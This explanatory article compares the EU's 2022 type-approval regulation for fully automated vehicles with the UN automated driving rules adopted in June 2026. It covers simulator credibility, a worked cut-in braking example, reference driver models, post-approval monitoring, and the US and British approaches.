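The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires the manufacturer of a fully automated vehicle to show, before sale, that the vehicle does not raise risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The overall requirement corresponds to a crash rate, and the scenario requirement to the crash probabilities that engineers estimate by simulation. A fleet that injured 80% fewer people than human drivers but was more dangerous than human drivers around stopped school buses would meet the first requirement and fail the second.

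This is a form of type approval, in which an authority examines a design before sale and its certificate covers every vehicle built to that design. The United Nations has written similar rules for international use.

### What each part of the assessment is for

The UN approach is known as multi-pillar assessment because it draws on several kinds of evidence. The EU regulation has the same parts.

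| Part | What it is meant to establish |
|---|---|
| Scenario catalogue | Which situations the vehicle must handle within its operational design domain (ODD) |
| Simulation | How it behaves across many variations, including some too dangerous to stage |
| Track tests | Whether the real vehicle behaves as the manufacturer claims in chosen scenarios |
| Road tests | Whether it copes with ordinary traffic and obeys local rules |
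| Audit | Whether the manufacturer can find and correct hazards, and whether its safety case holds together |
| In-service monitoring | Whether the vehicle is as safe on the road as the manufacturer claimed before approval |

The EU catalogue includes turns across traffic, cut-ins and crossing pedestrians. The manufacturer has to add other reasonably foreseeable critical situations, and should not limit its values for speeds and distances to those in existing databases. If the vehicle relies on remote staff, the scenarios must also include failures in that support, which would seem to include a wrong answer to a vehicle's query about a school bus.

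In GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group describes the UN rules as relying more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict test methods with pass marks. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

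### Adopted in June, in force in January at the earliest

The UN forum voted on two versions of the rules with different legal effects on 24 June 2026. Thirteen countries, including the United States, China and Canada, voted to add one version, a global technical regulation, to a 1998 agreement, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The regulation is a template, and each country decides how to put it into national law.

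The other version belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals. It is not yet law. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) lists it as draft Regulation No. 185 and gives member countries six months to object. The draft fails only if more than a fifth of the 62 members object, which means at least 13. That is unlikely, because more than half of the members took part in the June vote and all of those voted in favour. The regulation should take effect at the end of January 2027.

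WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a date about one month after the vote, but that was only when the objection period began.

Until then, the EU regulation is the best detailed example of such rules. The provisions described here come from the original text, which the Commission amended in March 2026. Europalov reports that the EU has limited fully automated vehicles to 1,500 registrations a year for each type, and that the Commission decided to lift the limit first for automated valet parking.

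### A suggested death rate

Neither the EU nor the UN rules set a binding crash rate. Sidley notes that the UN's global regulation avoids a single performance figure. The EU regulation comes closest, with a footnote that suggests a target of at most one death per 10 million hours of operation. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify the choice.

The target of one death in 10 million hours equals 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles at an average of 25 mph, compared with the American rate of 1.09 that RAND used. By RAND's rule, a fleet would need to drive 30 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that it met the target. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each working 12 hours a day, would take about four and a half years to drive that many hours.

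No manufacturer can do that before approval, so the figure can only be a target for the safety case, which has to reach it by combining simulated crash probabilities with estimates of how often each scenario occurs. Monitoring could eventually test the result, but getting a clear answer from a small fleet would take years.

### What makes a simulator credible

The manufacturer also has to show that its simulation tools can be trusted. The European Commission's regulation calls this a credibility assessment and requires the evidence to be provided in a "simulation handbook".

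The handbook starts with model management. The manufacturer must keep every version of the simulator that it used for certification and be able to trace each result to the version that produced it. It must also show that the staff who validate and use the tools have suitable training.

The manufacturer must also state what each simulator test is for, which assumptions the engineers made and where the model stops being valid. In June, the UN added a similar requirement for manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools (amendment summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, 2026).

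Verification checks whether the programmers implemented the model correctly. Engineers look for coding mistakes, estimate rounding errors and search for combinations of inputs that produce unrealistic behaviour. They also change the inputs slightly to see which affect the results most. If a small change in tyre grip turns a miss into a crash, they need to know the grip accurately.

They then compare the simulator with physical tests, using measures such as how often the sensors detect an object, the vehicle's position over time and when it starts to brake. The manufacturer has to say in advance how much disagreement it will accept and why.

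Finally, the engineers estimate how errors in the measurements and the model combine to affect the result. If the uncertainty is large, they have to add a safety margin to the pass mark for the simulated tests.

The procedure would expose many of the problems found when simulators were compared with real cars. Its main weakness is that the manufacturer chooses the measures and the acceptable error. The regulation also doesn't suggest the most useful measure for approval, which is how often a vehicle that passes a test in simulation fails the same test in reality.

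### What a manufacturer would show for a cut-in

The EU regulation gives a formula for when an automated vehicle must avoid a car that cuts in. It uses the time to collision, meaning the gap divided by the closing speed, at the moment the other car is 30 centimetres into the lane:

minimum time to collision = v / 2β + ρ + τ / 2

Here v is the closing speed, β is the braking deceleration, ρ is the delay before braking starts and τ is the time the braking takes to build up. For a vehicle with belted passengers, the regulation sets β at 6 metres per second squared, ρ at 0.1 seconds and τ at 0.3 seconds. The duty applies only if the other car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

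Suppose the automated vehicle is travelling at 30 metres per second and the other car at 25 metres per second. The closing speed is 5 metres per second, so the minimum time is 0.67 seconds and the minimum gap is 3.3 metres. With a gap of 5 metres, a system that waited a second before braking would hit the other car, which would count as a failure under the regulation.

Suppose the manufacturer's vehicle can brake at 8 metres per second squared, with the same delays as in the formula. Engineers repeat some simulated cut-ins on a track and find that the simulated vehicle may brake up to 0.1 seconds earlier and up to 0.5 metres per second squared harder than the real one. The table shows the result at the minimum gap for three closing speeds.

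| Closing speed (m/s) | Minimum gap (m) | Gap left in simulation (m) | Possible simulator error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 10.8 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 15 | 22.5 | 4.7 | 2.4 |

The simulated vehicle avoids all three collisions, but the result for the first cut-in is not good enough. Although this cut-in is the gentlest, it is the hardest to prove by simulation because the possible error is larger than the minimum gap. The manufacturer would have to improve the simulator or test that cut-in on the track.

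Weather adds a difficulty because the regulation applies the same limits in all conditions. On a slippery road where the vehicle could brake at only 5 metres per second squared, it would need 12.5 metres to avoid a car it was closing on at 10 metres per second. The minimum gap at that speed is 10.8 metres, so the vehicle would have to drive more slowly.

Simulation can't entirely replace the track tests. The authority chooses the test values and must carry out or witness cut-in tests on a track, including some in which a collision is unavoidable.

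### The careful driver in UN Regulation 157

The formula assumes that the other car keeps a steady speed. For situations that such formulas don't cover, UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires the system to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Lexploria's copy of the original text refers assessors for guidance to an appendix that contains a model of such a driver.

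The modelled driver notices a cut-in when the other car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane and a collision is less than two seconds away. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.6 metres per second squared. If this driver could avoid the collision, the cut-in is preventable and the automated system must avoid the collision. Otherwise, the system only has to reduce the collision's severity.

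Whether a cut-in counts as preventable depends on the model. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide moves sideways at 1 metre per second out of the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide, and the closing speed is 5 metres per second. When the car is 30 centimetres into the next lane, the modelled driver needs a gap of 4.9 metres to avoid it, and starts braking about 0.4 seconds later. Under the EU formula for fully automated vehicles, a gap of 3.3 metres is enough. A cut-in at 4 metres is therefore unpreventable for the modelled driver but preventable under the formula.

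Researchers at the EU's Joint Research Centre criticised this kind of model because its driver either does nothing or brakes fully. They found the same problem in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, an industry-proposed model that sets minimum safe distances. Real drivers often anticipate danger and slow down early. If the modelled driver had slowed by just 1 metre per second before the other car entered the lane, a gap of 3.6 metres would have been enough.

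Researchers proposed the Fuzzy Safety Model, which brakes gently when a gap becomes uncomfortable and harder as the danger grows. The amended Regulation 157 now includes it as a second reference driver. A reference driver that anticipates danger can avoid collisions in more cut-ins, so the choice of model affects how well an automated system must perform. Both models are guidance, which leaves room for disagreement about a cut-in where only one of them can avoid a collision.

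### How the rules would treat two known collisions

Under the EU regulation, when a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction, the vehicle must slow by at least 20 km/h before any impact. The regulation does not apply in California, but Waymo's collision with a child in Santa Monica shows how the requirement would work. The car slowed from 17 mph to just under 6, a reduction of about 18 km/h, so it would probably have fallen slightly short. A car that slowed from 25 mph to 12 would have met the requirement, even though it would have hit the child at twice the speed.

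The regulation also requires the vehicle to anticipate pedestrians who may be hidden, which is closer to what a careful driver would do near a school. It gives no speed or other figure for this, so the authority would have to judge whether 17 mph was slow enough.

After a collision, an automated vehicle must aim to stop and then reach a safe stationary state. It can't resume normal driving until self-checks or an operator confirm that it is safe. In San Francisco, a Cruise car stopped after a collision, then dragged a woman while pulling over to reach what it treated as a safe state. The rule's wording does not clearly forbid this. The general duty to avoid unreasonable risk would forbid it, but only if the manufacturer or the authority had considered that a person might be under the car.

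### Who checks the simulator and who can withdraw approval

The manufacturer validates its own simulator and judges its simulation team's expertise. The approval authority may not replace that judgement of expertise with its own. It must review the documents, but it can choose whether to run physical tests to check the complete simulation tool. A cautious authority could therefore examine a simulator closely while another relied mostly on the handbook.

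After approval, the manufacturer has to report serious crashes without delay and certain other safety problems within a month. It must also show in a yearly report that the vehicle's performance is consistent with the assessment made before sale. Under the regulation, these figures should be given per hour or per kilometre, so the authority knows how much the vehicles were driven as well as how many events occurred. American crash reporting has no such requirement. The European figures go to authorities, however, and are not automatically made public.

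These data can lead to the loss of approval, but only indirectly. The manufacturer needs a certificate for its safety management system, which lasts at most three years. The authority must withdraw the certificate if it discovers major failures to comply that the manufacturer does not immediately address. Without the certificate, the vehicle can lose its approval. No particular number of crashes triggers this process, and a manufacturer that quickly corrects each fault could probably keep its approval.

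### The United States and Britain

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and no federal authority approves an automated driving system before sale. The federal regulator mostly acts afterwards, through investigations and recalls. States can require permits, as California does. Inside Global Tech reported in May 2026 that no federal safety rule for these systems was in force, and the vote in June did not create one. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) explains that countries in the 1998 agreement are expected to start a process for adopting all or part of the text. A country that decides it can't has to explain why.

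Britain is taking a different approach. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish safety principles meant to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that their use makes Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be. Ministers can suspend or withdraw an authorisation. As of late 2026 the system is still incomplete, and the government plans to implement it fully in the second half of 2027.

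Crash statistics can help to test the second aim. They are much less useful for the first, because there is no separate crash rate for careful and competent drivers. Testing the first aim will probably require a driver model, which would raise the same arguments about reaction times and caution as in Regulation 157. The Act does not set a crash rate for either aim.

### Objections to the new rules

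Manufacturers have mostly welcomed the UN rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), their international association, OICA, told the forum that countries still need to harmonise their rules on the use of automated vehicles. The concern is reasonable because an approved vehicle may still face different traffic laws in each country. *ADS* also reports that China is preparing more detailed national rules based on the UN text, so a manufacturer may need extra evidence to sell there.

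The lack of fixed pass marks is harder to assess. Flexible rules suit vehicles with very different ODDs, and they make it harder for a company to tune its software to a short list of tests. But two authorities could disagree about whether the same safety case is good enough, and under the 1958 agreement, approval by the more lenient one would be valid in the other's country. Switzerland asked whether authorities that only receive approvals from other countries also need the expertise that the regulation requires. Britain's representative answered that only the authorities granting approvals need it.

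Richard Damm, who chairs the UN working party, told AFP that the regulation was "not a compromise on safety". The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* more cautiously describes the rules as the beginning of a framework, not the final validation of the technology. The FIA's description seems better because so much still depends on how authorities interpret the rules. The UN is still drafting guidance on safety cases and simulator credibility, and GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases and in-service monitoring on the agenda for a new working group that meets in The Hague in December 2026.
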